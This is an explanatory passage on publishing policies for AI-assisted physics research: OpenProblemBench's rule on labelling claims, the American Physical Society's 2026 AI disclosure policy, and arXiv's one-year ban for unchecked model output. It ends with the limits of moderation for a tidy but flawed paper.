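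Authors can also label the status of each claim. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests models on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, expects every solution to distinguish established results, conditional conclusions, heuristics and remaining gaps. In a paper about 4π³ + π² + π, the sphere volumes would be established results and the link to electromagnetism would be a remaining gap.

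The American Physical Society, which publishes the *Physical Review* journals, announced a new AI policy on 17 June 2026, according to Academic Jobs. Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals* reports that authors may now use AI for scientific reasoning but must disclose the tool's name and version, the kind of help it gave and the instructions they provided.

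The code of conduct of arXiv, the preprint server where physicists post papers before peer review, holds each author fully responsible for a paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in Research Information). In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references and leftover comments from the model as examples. After the ban, some authors must get their work through peer review elsewhere, typically three times, before they can post freely again.

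These penalties target carelessness that a moderator can prove from the text. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that the growing number of suspect submissions already puts a major strain on its staff and volunteers. They are therefore unlikely to have time to test derivations as well. A tidy paper about 4π³ + π² + π with genuine references would not trigger the ban, and its readers would have to find the fault themselves.
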